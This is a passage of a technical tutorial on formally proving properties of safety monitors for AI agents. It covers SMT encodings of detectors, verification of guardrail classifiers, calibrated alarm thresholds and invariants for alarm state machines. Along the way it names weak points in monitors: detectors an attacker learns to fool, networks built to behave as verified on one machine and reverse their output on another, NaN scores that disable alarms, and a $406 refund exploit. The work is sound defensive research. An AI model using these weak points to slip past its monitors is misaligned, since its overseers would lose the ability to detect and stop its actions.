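With two classes, such as "safe" and "unsafe", there is one term on the left, and taking the logarithm turns the condition into z₁ − z₂ > 0.847298. With three classes there are two terms, and the logarithm of their sum does not split into separate linear conditions. For example, the first class has a probability of about 0.696 when z₁ leads the other scores by 1.2 and 2.0, and about 0.708 when the leads are 1.2 and 2.2. Neither lead has a fixed cut-off, because a larger lead over one class can make up for a smaller lead over another.

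Linear conditions can still settle many three-class cases. If z₁ leads both other scores by at least 1.541, its class has a probability above 0.7, and if either lead is 0.847 or less, the probability is below 0.7. A delta-complete solver or further linear approximations can handle the remaining cases. A property about which class has the highest probability avoids the difficulty because softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the solver only has to compare z₁ with z₂ and z₃.

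## Learned detectors inside a monitor

Every query so far has represented the detector only as p, a number between 0 and 1 that the solver may choose freely. This adds almost no computation and works with any model, but the resulting proofs do not show that the monitor detects anything. The formula can instead encode the detector and compute p from the data the detector reads. This makes proofs about detection possible, but they take a lot of computation, and each one needs a property that someone can write as a formula.

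### Rules that hold whatever the detector does

A proof that leaves the detector's output p free covers every detector that could feed the monitor, including a faulty one that always returns 0 and one that an attacker has learned to fool. The team can replace the detector without rerunning the proof, as long as the range check stays in place.

The Formal Context Protocol, the system that Shashank built to check AI-written software, sorts rules by how much they depend on a learned part:

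- A rule is *enforced* if it holds for every possible output of the model.
- A rule is *delegated* if some outputs break it, but it holds whenever the model's output meets a stated condition, called the model's contract.
- A rule is *broken* if it can fail even when the model meets its contract.

Let M be the code, A the assumptions about everything else, C the contract and φ the rule. We write M ⊨ X when every run of M satisfies X. A rule is enforced if M ⊨ (A ⇒ φ). For a delegated rule, this condition fails but M ⊨ (A ∧ C ⇒ φ) holds.

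In Shashank's study, the learned part is the agent's own model, which proposes tool calls. Its contract comes directly from the rule and requires the model's proposal to obey that rule even if the code passes the proposal on unchanged. A detector doesn't propose tool calls, so the engineer has to write its contract by hand. For the example monitor, the contract might require the detector to give every destructive command a score of at least 0.8.

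| Rule for the example monitor | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule flag up and a ≥ 0.5, the level is at least medium | enforced | the flag and the anomaly rate already add up to 0.4 |
| Every destructive command gets at least medium | delegated | p ≥ 0.8 contributes at least 0.4 |
| Every destructive command gets high | broken | even p = 1 gives only 0.5 when the other signals are 0 |

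Improving the detector cannot repair the broken rule, because the fault is in the weights. For the delegated rule, the solver has reduced a claim about the monitor to a claim about the detector, which still needs evidence. Shashank proves that a delegated rule holds only up to the first turn in which the model violates its contract, so the guarantee may not last through a long run.

Shashank tried the classification on a returns assistant for an online shop, with nine checkable rules, one of which restricts refunds over $150. A guard of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine for every possible model output. The ninth was broken because the assistant's instructions contradicted each other. When a customer pressed the "Talk to a human" button, the assistant had to hand the conversation over at once but also ask whether there was anything else. Without the guard, all nine rules were delegated,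 and the first attack the solver found was a $406 refund in the opening turn.

Shashank also made eight faulty copies of the guard, each with a one-line bug. Six of the bugs turned an enforced rule into a delegated one, so nothing goes wrong until the model breaks that rule. In 18 conversations with three language models, the correct guard never had to block a proposal, so testing with such conversations could easily have missed a bug in the blocking code. The solver checked each version in under a second.

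### Encoding linear heads and decision trees

The simplest detector to encode is a linear head. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and usually passes z through a sigmoid to get a score p. Applying the inverse sigmoid to a threshold on p gives an equivalent threshold on z, so the encoding needs only linear arithmetic.

If each input has its own range, a proof does not need a solver. For example, a detector might compute z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.2. The lowest z comes from the smallest x₁, because its weight is positive, and the largest x₂, because its weight is negative. That gives 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7, so p is at least 0.66 for every input in those ranges. The calculation takes one step per input, so it scales to thousands of inputs. If other linear conditions connect the inputs, the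 problem becomes a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

A decision tree asks a series of questions such as "is x₁ at most 0.5?" and ends at a leaf with a fixed output. It translates directly into nested `ite` terms:

```
(ite (<= x1 0.5)
     (ite (<= x2 0.3) 0.1 0.6)
     0.9)
```

This tree has three leaves, each covering a box of inputs. A program can check a property of a single tree by testing the output of each leaf whose box overlaps the allowed inputs, so the work grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

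Tree-based detectors usually add up the outputs of many trees, which makes verification much harder because the solver has to consider which combinations of leaves a single input can reach. Deciding whether the total can reach a given value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is because trees can encode a SAT formula with three variables per clause. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 when the clause is true and 0 otherwise, so the total equals the number of clauses exactly when an input satisfies all of them. A method that is fast for every tree ensemble would therefore also solve every SAT problem quickly.

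### Encoding a ReLU network

A neural network alternates between weighted sums and a simple non-linear function. The most common such function in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise: y = max(0, x). Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, encodes it as two implications:

(x > 0 → y = x) ∧ (x ≤ 0 → y = 0).

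The formula for a whole network is about as long as the network, but each unit splits the problem into two cases, so n units can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations, each of which is a linear problem. Like verifying tree ensembles, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017.

The small network that Sena and colleagues used in their rounding example has two units:

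f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) + max(0, x₁ + 4x₂).

Suppose that x₁ lies between 0.7 and 0.8, x₂ lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the claim is that f is always at least 2.52. The counterexample query is:

```
(declare-const x1 Real)
(declare-const x2 Real)
(define-fun relu ((v Real)) Real (ite (> v 0.0) v 0.0))
(define-fun f () Real
  (+ (relu (- (* 2.0 x1) (* 3.0 x2)))
     (relu (+ x1 (* 4.0 x2)))))
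(assert (and (<= 0.7 x1 0.8) (<= 0.45 x2 0.55)))
(assert (< f 2.52))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *unsat*. To check this by hand, start with the second unit, whose input is at least 0.7 + 4 × 0.45 = 2.5. That unit is always active, so it needs no case split. The first unit's input can be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.25, so both cases matter:

- If it is positive, f = 3x₁ + x₂, which is at least 2.1 + 0.45 = 2.55.
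- If it is zero or negative, f = x₁ + 4x₂. In this case 3x₂ ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 1.4, so x₂ is at least 0.466 and f is at least 2.56.

Finding a range for each unit and adding the ranges takes less computation. The first unit is at least 0 and the second at least 2.5, so f is at least 2.5. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the claim, because the first unit is 0 only when x₂ is above its minimum. Separate ranges lose that connection, and the loss gets worse with every layer.

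Sigmoids inside a network have no exact linear encoding. Albarghouthi replaces the curve with a row of boxes, so for an input between 0 and 1, for example, the output may be anything from 0.5 to about 0.73. As with interval bounds on rounding, *unsat* results also hold for the real network, but counterexamples may not.

### What network verifiers can handle

Attempts to verify networks with ordinary SMT solvers began around 2010 but, according to Sena and colleagues, did not get far beyond toy examples. The breakthrough was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends the simplex method by letting a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent. The program repairs the inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into two cases only when repairs keep failing. Its best-known test was on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each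 network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters set by training.

The strongest tools now work mostly by branch and bound. They compute bounds for the whole network, often on a graphics processor, and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose to give an answer. These bounds are more precise than the simple ranges above because they keep some of the dependencies between units. One such tool, α,β-CROWN, won the latest annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). NeuralSAT, which came fourth of 13 tools, is closer to Z3 in design because it combines a SAT-style search with a theory solver made for networks.

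The competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. These are some of the groups:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 |

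The number of parameters does not reliably predict how hard a verification problem is. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow changes to only one pixel, which fixes most of the network's behaviour in advance, while others allow changes to all 150,528 pixel values. The sentence classifier is the closest to a monitor for language models, but its input is only 30 numbers. Another program must compute those numbers from the sentence, and a proof about the classifier does not cover that program.

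Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify because they multiply computed values by one another and use softmax, and a ReLU case split captures neither operation. To make the problem manageable, the α,β-CROWN team built image transformers with two or three layers and three attention heads each, and replaced a standard component with a simpler one. These networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The task is to determine whether the answer can change when every pixel value moves by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A guardrail classifier with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these networks, and nobody seems to have verified one from end to end.

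Network verifiers can also be wrong. The competition organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for an incorrect one. A late bug made one entrant, Agate, return invalid counterexamples. Another, SobolBox, can report *unsat* after sampling the network's outputs, and its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, was developed over two months with an AI coding assistant. Its high place is good evidence that it works, but an engineer who depends on an *unsat* from any of these tools should check it with a second tool.

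### Verified networks on real hardware

The tools in the competition mostly prove facts about a network over the real numbers, so rounding can undermine their proofs just as it can for a weighted sum. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that a floating-point sum also depends on the order of the additions, which can vary between processors and software libraries. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help unless the deployed network uses the same precision. The paper also describes networks built to exploit these differences, which behave as verified in one environment and reverse their predictions in another.

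The competition's organisers had a milder form of the problem. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it broke the property to within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it, and both counted as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input conditions exactly, and the judges recomputed its output with one fixed version of standard software. If the output met the output conditions only to within 10⁻⁴, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against tools that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome in such borderline cases still depends on the implementation.

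For a detector from a trusted source, the simplest remedy is probably again to prove a bound with a margin, such as p ≥ 0.81 where the monitor needs p ≥ 0.8. Ordinary rounding differences should be far smaller than 0.01, but tests on the deployment hardware should confirm this. A margin offers little protection against a network that someone built to misbehave.

### Two properties of a wildfire detector

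*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) studies the network that makes the final decision in an industrial system that looks for new fires from the air. The network compares two small infrared images, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and returns a confidence score. It has 92,481 parameters, and the verification tool was α,β-CROWN.

Their first property was monotonicity, meaning that a stronger fire signal should not lower the score. They took 2,011 pairs of a recorded background and a fire pattern, added the pattern to the current image, and multiplied its strength by a factor s between 1 and 2. To express this in a form the verifier accepts, they put a linear layer in front of the network. The layer takes s as its only input and produces the images, with the background and the pattern built into its constants. Each query then has one variable, and the verifier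 checks whether the score ever drops below its value at s = 1.

All the queries finished within five minutes. The property held for 1,134 pairs (56%) and failed for 877 (44%). It is weaker than full monotonicity, because a score that rises and then partly falls back still passes if it stays above its starting value. The failures are hard to interpret because Refaeli and colleagues do not report how large the drops were or whether any of them took the score below the alarm threshold. Rounding alone could also explain some of the counterexamples, since the two scores are equal at s = 1, which leaves no margin there.

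The second property was that blur should never hide a fire. A distant fire is smaller than a pixel, and the optics spread its energy over a 5-by-5 patch in a pattern that varies slightly between sensors. The query has four variables: the fire's position within the pixel (two numbers), the amount of blur and the fire's intensity. The score must stay above the alarm threshold for every allowed combination.

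The manufacturer's blur function was too complex for the verifier, so Refaeli and colleagues trained a second network, with 18,521 parameters, to imitate it. They checked on test samples that the imitation's errors were smaller than the sensor's noise, but did not prove this for all inputs. An *unsat* result therefore applies to the imitation, and extending it to the real optics requires a further argument.

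| Property | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger signal | 1,134 | 877 | 0 |
| Blur | 548 | 212 | 1,251 |

The blur results add up to 2,011, although the experiment's description mentions 1,698 images. With either total, most of the queries reached the four-hour limit. On average, counterexamples took 44 seconds to find and proofs took more than two hours. Both experiments used the same detector, so the extra difficulty came from the property, which has four variables and involves a second network.

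Refaeli and colleagues examine the backgrounds and fire patterns that make queries fail and use them to choose new training data. For a monitor, the equivalent of a timeout is a detector that remains a free input.

### A guardrail classifier checked at its last layer

Refaeli and colleagues could write their properties because the strength of a fire signal and the blur of a lens are measurable physical quantities. Text has no comparable scale. An image classifier should usually give the same answer when every pixel changes slightly, but adding the single word "not" can reverse the meaning of a command.

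A guardrail classifier uses a large network to turn a prompt into a long list of numbers, called the final hidden vector, and a linear head with a sigmoid to turn that vector into a score. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) check only the head. They trained three classifiers to recognise toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Their method has four steps:

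1. Run 10,000 known harmful examples through the classifier and record the hidden vectors.
2. Rotate the coordinates to follow the main directions in which the vectors vary.
3. Draw the smallest box around the vectors. In a second version, sort the vectors into clusters first and draw a box around each.
4. Compute the lowest score in the box, by choosing the lower or upper end of each side according to the sign of its weight.

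The last step is the same calculation as for the linear head above, so it is exact and needs no solver. If the lowest score is above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags every prompt whose vector falls inside the box. Kezins and colleagues tested all three classifiers with one box and with several, at two thresholds, and in every case the boxes contained a point that the classifier would miss.

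Such a point may not correspond to a real prompt. A classifier accepts only finitely many prompts up to its length limit, while a box contains infinitely many points, so nearly all of those points match no prompt. The worst point is the corner where each coordinate is at the end of its range that lowers the score, and the vectors of real prompts may never come close to it. Kezins and colleagues cannot turn a point back into text to check. A box can also contain harmless prompts. The GPT-2 box had a precision of only 56% on new examples, so some low scores inside it may be correct.

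Running the classifiers gives better evidence of real misses. Among the 10,000 harmful examples, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below their best thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. One example is a list of hostile stereotypes about women followed by an irrelevant reply. A single box around all the examples includes these low-scoring ones, so the check on it had to fail. The formal step therefore added little to the finding that the classifiers miss some toxic text, though it would have added something if a box had passed.

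Even then, the guarantee would have been narrow for the largest model. When Kezins and colleagues built the Llama box from 9,900 harmful examples and tested it on another 100, only 23% of the new ones fell inside. That 23% is the box's recall, the share of harmful text that a successful proof would have covered. The classifier's own recall was 100% on a test with 100 harmful examples. That result is consistent with its score of 0.003 on one of the 10,000 examples, since 100 examples are too few to rule out a small rate of misses.

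Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the harmful vectors and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. At the best thresholds, that share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These figures are exact for the fitted distributions, but the distributions may fit the data badly. On the test examples, BERT flagged 86% of the harmful text and Llama flagged all of it. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its share from 55% to 100%, but going by the published accuracy figures, it then also flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test examples.

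### Why detection has no formula

A query to prove that the detector works would have the form

∀x (harmful(x) → p(x) ≥ 0.8).

Proving that a learned detector flags every harmful input requires a formula about the network and a formula that separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Nobody has the second formula. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising cats and translating English into Hindi, which people use deep learning for because they cannot define these tasks mathematically. If an exact, computable formula for harm existed, the monitor could evaluate it directly and would not need the detector.

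Engineers therefore prove substitute properties, such as stability under small changes, monotonicity, or correct behaviour in a region around known examples. Checking any of these can expose a real fault, but a detector that returns 0.5 for every input satisfies the first two.

### Calibrated thresholds

Statistical methods offer a different kind of guarantee, which relies on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless instead of a general definition of harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to choose the alarm threshold. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety signal crosses the threshold, and the user chooses whether to limit false alarms or missed detections.

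Take missed detections, with a detector that gives higher scores to more dangerous commands. The team collects n harmful examples that played no part in training and picks a largest acceptable miss rate ε. For a threshold t, let m be the number of examples that score below t. The rule is to use the highest t for which

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

With 199 examples and ε = 0.05, m can be at most 9, so t is the tenth-lowest score. The added 1 in the numerator accounts for the next, unseen case. Because of it, a 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful examples and a 0.1% limit needs at least 999, which may be hard to collect for rare and serious incidents.

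The method guarantees that the chance of missing a new harmful case is at most ε, on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn. An unlucky set can give a threshold with a higher miss rate. A stricter version keeps the miss rate below ε for all but a chosen small fraction of possible sets, but it produces more false alarms.

Both versions assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. An attacker who searches for wording the detector misses breaks this assumption, and an update to the agent may break it too. The guarantee also holds only on average over cases, so the monitor could miss one rare kind of attack every time and still meet its limit.

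A monitor can meet the limit and still be useless, because one that always raises an alarm misses nothing. Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms and counted how many unsafe cases the monitor caught. It caught nearly all of them with a detector trained for the task. On conversations where people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, it never caught as many as 80% with Llama Guard as the detector. On mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, it caught over 90% of errors using a separate checking model at a false-alarm limit of about 30%, but only about half using the answering model's own confidence.

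A calibrated threshold can supply the evidence that a delegated rule needs. Suppose the 199 examples are destructive commands and the tenth-lowest score is 0.62. In the example monitor, p = 0.62 contributes only 0.31, so a command with no other warning signs would still get a low level. The programmer can add a rule that raises the level from low to medium whenever p is at least 0.62. A solver can prove, treating p as a free variable, that the code applies this rule to every input, and the calibration limits how often a destructive command scores below 0.62. Together, the proof and the calibration support the claim that at most 5% of destructive commands get a low level, on average and for commands like those in the sample. The new rule must not lower a high level to medium, because that would bring back the monotonicity fault in which a stronger warning lowered the level.

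## Monitors with memory

The queries so far cover one call to the monitor or two calls side by side. But the example monitor raises an alarm after two high scores in a row, so it must store state between calls. "The alarm stays on until a person resets it" is a claim about a whole run, which may last for millions of steps.

A single query about one call cannot settle this claim. A high score turns the alarm on if the previous score was also high and leaves it off otherwise, and a formula over p, r and a has no variable that distinguishes the two cases. An engineer could write out a run with a copy of every variable for each step, but a formula for 1,000 steps does not cover step 1,001. To cover runs of every length, the engineer needs induction, which requires a description of the monitor's state.

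### States, steps and invariants

A transition system consists of a set of states, a condition that picks out the starting states, and a rule for which state can follow which. *AutoINV* (2026), a system for verifying circuit designs, writes these as a list of variables, a starting formula and a formula that relates the variables before and after one step. The alarm's state has two parts, the mode (normal or alarm) and a counter c:

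- The monitor starts in normal mode with c = 0.
- In normal mode, a high level adds 1 to c, and any other level sets c to 0. If c reaches exactly 2, the monitor switches to alarm mode.
- In alarm mode, c stays the same until a reset, which returns the monitor to normal mode with c = 0.

In SMT-LIB, `on` is true in alarm mode, and the names ending in 2 hold the values after the step:

```
(declare-const on Bool)
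(declare-const c Int)
(declare-const high Bool)
(declare-const reset Bool)
(define-fun c2 () Int
  (ite on (ite reset 0 c) (ite high (+ c 1) 0)))
(define-fun on2 () Bool
  (ite on (not reset) (= c2 2)))
```

Both `high` and `reset` are free inputs, so a proof covers every sequence of levels and every moment when someone might press the reset button.

A state is reachable if some run leads to it from a starting state. The system has a safety property of this kind exactly when every reachable state satisfies it, as *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3* (2025) puts the definition. Listing the reachable states is often impossible, so the engineer looks for an inductive invariant, a condition J that meets two requirements:

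Start(x) → J(x), so J holds at the start;

J(x) ∧ Step(x, x′) → J(x′), so every step preserves J.

If a condition J holds in every starting state, and every step from a state satisfying J leads to another state satisfying J, then J holds after any number of steps. *A Primal-Dual Perspective on Program Verification Algorithms (Extended Version)* (2025) calls J a safe inductive invariant if it also excludes every bad state. Each requirement becomes a counterexample query. In the start query, the solver searches for a starting state that violates J. In the step query, it searches for a state that satisfies J but has a successor that does not.

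The claim about the alarm refers to the past, so the engineer adds a variable `due` to the formula, but not to the program. `due` becomes true when the monitor enters alarm mode and false at the next reset. The claim is now a condition on single states: if `due` is true, the monitor is in alarm mode.

```
(declare-const due Bool)
(define-fun due2 () Bool
  (or (and on2 (not on)) (and due (not reset))))
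(push 1)
(assert (and (not on) (= c 0) (not due)))
(assert (and due (not on)))
(check-sat)
(pop 1)
(assert (=> due on))
(assert (and due2 (not on2)))
(check-sat)
```

Both queries return *unsat*. At the start, `due` is false, so the property holds trivially. If `due` is true after a step, either the monitor has just entered alarm mode, or `due` was already true and nobody pressed reset. In the second case, the monitor was in alarm mode before the step and stays there because there was no reset.

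The proof covers only the steps in the rule. If the monitor process crashes in alarm mode and restarts in normal mode, the alarm clears without a reset. If an engineer adds a restart as a possible step, the step query will return *sat*, and the engineer can then change the code to save the mode on disk. The variable `reset` stands for any reset, and whether only a person can send one depends on how the system is built.

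### A running average

Many monitors smooth their scores so that one odd reading does not trigger a response. Suppose the example monitor keeps an average m, which starts at 0 and changes with each score s by the rule

m′ = 0.9m + 0.1s.

The claim is that m stays between 0 and 1. The start query is trivially *unsat*. The step query assumes 0 ≤ m ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 1, and asks for an m′ outside the range:

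```
(declare-const m Real)
(declare-const s Real)
(define-fun m2 () Real (+ (* 0.9 m) (* 0.1 s)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 m 1.0) (<= 0.0 s 1.0)))
(assert (or (< m2 0.0) (> m2 1.0)))
(check-sat)
```

The solver returns *unsat*, because neither term can be negative and together they are at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The proof assumes the bound on s that the solver has already proved for the scoring code.

Suppose a programmer types 0.2 instead of 0.1. The step query then returns *sat*, for example with m = 1 and s = 1. The fault is real but takes several steps to appear. If every score is 1, the average after n steps is 2(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which first exceeds 1 at the seventh step, so a test that feeds in six scores would pass.

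Rounding does not break the correct version, because it preserves order and 0.9 + 0.1 is exactly 1 in double precision. NaN is a bigger problem here than in a single call, because one NaN score makes every later average NaN, which disables any alarm based on m for the rest of the run.

### A true property that fails the step query

The claim that c is at most 2 holds at the start. The step query asserts c ≤ 2 and c′ > 2, and the solver returns *sat* because a high level in normal mode with c = 2 gives c′ = 3.

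When a query about a single call returns *sat*, the encoding contains a failure, but a step query can also return *sat* by starting from a state that no run reaches, as it does here. The counter c reaches 2 only in a step that also switches the monitor to alarm mode, and a reset sets the counter to 0, so the monitor is never in normal mode with c = 2. The claim that c is at most 2 is true of every reachable state, but it is not inductive, because it allows a step to start in normal mode with c = 2.

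The repair is to prove the stronger property that c is at most 2, and at most 1 in normal mode. From normal mode with c ≤ 1, a high level makes c′ at most 2. If c′ is 2, the monitor enters alarm mode, where 2 is allowed. Otherwise c′ is at most 1. Any other level sets c′ to 0. In alarm mode c stays the same, and a reset sets it to 0. Both queries now return *unsat*.

If a damaged save file or a second thread put the monitor in the unreachable state, normal mode with c = 2, the next high levels would take c to 3, 4 and 5. The code tests for exactly 2, so it would raise no alarm however long the highs continued. Testing for "at least 2" has no downside and would raise the alarm at the next high.

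The invariant on c is mainly useful for proving other claims, such as that two high levels in a row, with no reset, leave the monitor in alarm mode. The query for this claim uses two copies of the step and starts from an arbitrary state in normal mode. Without an invariant, the solver can start from c = 2 and count past the threshold, or start from c = −5 and fail to reach it in two steps. The invariant therefore needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. With 0 ≤ c ≤ 1 in normal mode, the query returns *unsat*.

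### Assuming more than one earlier state

Another option is to keep the original claim, c ≤ 2, and use 2-induction. The start query checks the claim in the first two states of every run. The step query assumes the claim holds in two consecutive states and checks whether the next state can have c > 2.

The third state can have c = 3 only if the second is normal mode with c = 2. No state leads to normal mode with c = 2, because a step from normal mode that gives c = 2 switches to alarm mode, and returning from alarm mode always gives c = 0. The step query returns *unsat*, so the claim holds in every run, and nobody had to invent the extra condition.

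The general method, k-induction, checks the property in the first k states, then assumes it for any k states in a row and proves it for the next. Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published it in 2000 for use with SAT solvers. A larger k excludes more unreachable states, but the formulas grow, and for some true properties no k is large enough.

### What the answer of each method means

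Bounded model checking is the simplest method. It encodes the initial states and k copies of the step, and the solver checks whether the property can fail within those k steps. *Sat* gives a complete run from an initial state, which is a real failure of the encoded monitor. *Unsat* rules out failures only in the first k steps. For example, if a monitor keeps the last 20 actions in a fixed array and mishandles the 21st, a check to depth 20 misses the error.

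Sometimes the bound has a justification. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes bounded checks of an agent's tool calls, with up to 10 declared capabilities and sequences of up to 8 calls. With one extra symbol for anything undeclared, there are at most 11⁸, or about 214 million, sequences. Metere ties the length to the number of calls that the runtime holds in its transaction buffer, so the bound is justified only to the extent that this link holds. The alarm is an easier case because it has only three reachable states, all of which appear within two steps. A check to depth 2 therefore visits them all, but showing that there are no others takes a separate argument.

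IC3, also known as PDR, searches for an invariant automatically. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as keeping a series of conditions called frames. Frame 0 contains the starting states, and frame i contains every state reachable within i steps, usually along with some that are not. IC3 checks whether one step from the latest frame can reach a bad state. If so, it works backwards through possible predecessors. If an earlier frame cannot lead to one of them, it adds a clause that excludes that state, then tries to carry the clause forward into later frames.

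For the alarm, the bad states have c > 2, and the solver finds their predecessor, the state in normal mode with c = 2. No starting state leads there, so the method adds a clause that excludes it. Together with c ≤ 2, this clause implies that c is at most 1 in normal mode, the condition the engineer worked out by hand. Every step preserves this condition, so two neighbouring frames become identical and the search ends. Each query involves only one step, however long the runs are.

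Constrained Horn clauses are a format for stating the same problem. The engineer leaves the invariant as an unknown relation, writes the requirements as rules, and asks the solver to find a relation that satisfies them all:

```
(set-logic HORN)
(declare-fun Inv (Bool Int) Bool)
(assert (Inv false 0))
(assert (forall ((on Bool) (c Int) (high Bool)
                 (reset Bool) (on2 Bool) (c2 Int))
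  (=> (and (Inv on c)
           (= c2 (ite on (ite reset 0 c) (ite high (+ c 1) 0)))
           (= on2 (ite on (not reset) (= c2 2))))
      (Inv on2 c2))))
(assert (forall ((on Bool) (c Int))
  (=> (and (Inv on c) (> c 2)) false)))
(check-sat)
```

Here the answers mean the opposite of what they mean in a counterexample query. *Sat* means that a suitable invariant exists and the property holds, while *unsat* means that some run reaches a bad state. Z3 solves such problems with an engine called Spacer, which builds on IC3.

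| Method | A reported violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | a real run from the start | the property holds for the first k steps |
| k-induction | real if the start query found it, perhaps unreachable if the step query did | the property holds in runs of any length |
| IC3/PDR | a real run from the start | the property holds in runs of any length, and the invariant is available |
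| Horn clauses | a real run from the start (*unsat*) | the property holds in runs of any length, and the invariant is available (*sat*) |

"Real" here means real in the encoding, where a free input may still take a value that never occurs in practice. With unlimited integers, no method can always find an answer, so IC3 and Horn solvers may run forever or return *unknown*. When they find an invariant, it is worth saving because a different solver can check it with an ordinary start query and step query, so the engineer does not have to trust the search that produced it.

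### Why "eventually" needs a different argument

"Every alarm is eventually reviewed" is a liveness property, and no invariant of the alarm can prove it. A monitor that stays in alarm mode forever satisfies every invariant above. In the encoding, `reset` is unconstrained, so it can be false at every step. The state with alarm mode on and c = 2 then repeats forever, and this infinite run is a counterexample to the property.

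A proof of liveness needs a progress argument, which identifies a whole number that cannot go below zero and keeps falling until the desired event happens. Suppose alarms wait in a queue and reviewers take them in order of arrival. Each completed review moves every waiting alarm forward one place, so the fifth alarm in the queue is reviewed after four others. A solver can check that each review lowers a waiting alarm's position, but the proof also assumes that the reviewers keep working, which the solver cannot check. This argument fails if urgent alarms go to the front, because a less urgent one can then move backwards and might wait forever even though the reviewers never stop.

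A deadline turns the claim into a safety property, because a finite run can now violate it. Some deadlines follow from the code alone. If every score from now on is 0, the running average falls below 0.4 within nine steps, since 0.9⁹ is about 0.387. A solver can prove this with nine copies of the update step, starting from any average m between 0 and 1.

Code cannot make a person review an alarm within 30 steps, but it can stop the agent if nobody has done so by then. The claim then becomes that within 30 steps of an alarm, either someone has reviewed it or the monitor has stopped the agent. An engineer can prove this by induction with a timer in the state. The limit is in steps rather than minutes, and if the monitor takes a step only when the agent acts, the timer pauses while the agent is idle.

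Galletta (2026), in *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, builds this restriction into a policy language for monitors inside the Linux kernel. The language's "eventually" always has a finite time limit, and a policy's verdict is ok, pending or violated. Pending means that the policy has an open obligation whose outcome depends on later events. Galletta calls such rules "bounded-response liveness", although the time limit makes them safety properties under Alpern and Schneider's definition.

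The distinction is easy to miss. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, describe a clinical agent for Traditional Chinese Medicine that moves through nine states, including COLLECT (gathering symptoms), PRESCRIBE, REVIEW and ABORTED. They give two formulas as safety invariants, where □ means "always", ◇ "eventually" and ○ "in the next state":

□(PRESCRIBE ⇒ ◇(REVIEW ∨ ABORTED))

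□((COLLECT ∧ completeness < 0.6 ∧ ¬forced) ⇒ ○COLLECT)

The formula about COLLECT is a safety property. It requires the agent to keep collecting while its information is less than 60% complete, unless a fallback forces it to move on. Two consecutive states are enough to show a violation. The formula about PRESCRIBE is a liveness property, which an agent violates if, for example, it stays in PRESCRIBE forever.

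Liu and colleagues state that the software enforces both formulas by construction, because it rejects illegal transitions. Rejecting transitions can prevent the agent from moving from PRESCRIBE to a forbidden state, but it cannot make the agent leave PRESCRIBE. Their design also has timeouts to prevent stalls. If a timeout always moves a stuck prescription to ABORTED, the agent cannot stay in PRESCRIBE forever, and the claim can be proved as a deadline. The design also lets the system roll back to an earlier saved state after a fault. If a rollback can return the agent from PRESCRIBE to planning, the agent might repeat that loop indefinitely without a review.

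The state machine has only nine states, so a model checker could settle these questions quickly, with the agent's confidence scores as free inputs. Liu and colleagues note that such a check is possible in principle but leave it to future work. Their suite of 21 regression tests does cover the state machine. A design argument and tests support the PRESCRIBE formula, but nobody has proved it yet.

### Aircraft monitors checked with Z3

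In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer apply induction to monitors for unmanned aircraft. They use Lola, a language for monitors that read streams of sensor values and compute new streams from them. Any formula in Lola can refer to earlier or later values. For example, a count of consecutive altitude violations is 0 when the altitude is acceptable and otherwise the previous count plus 1. Each reference to another time needs a default value in case that time is before the start or after the end of the flight.

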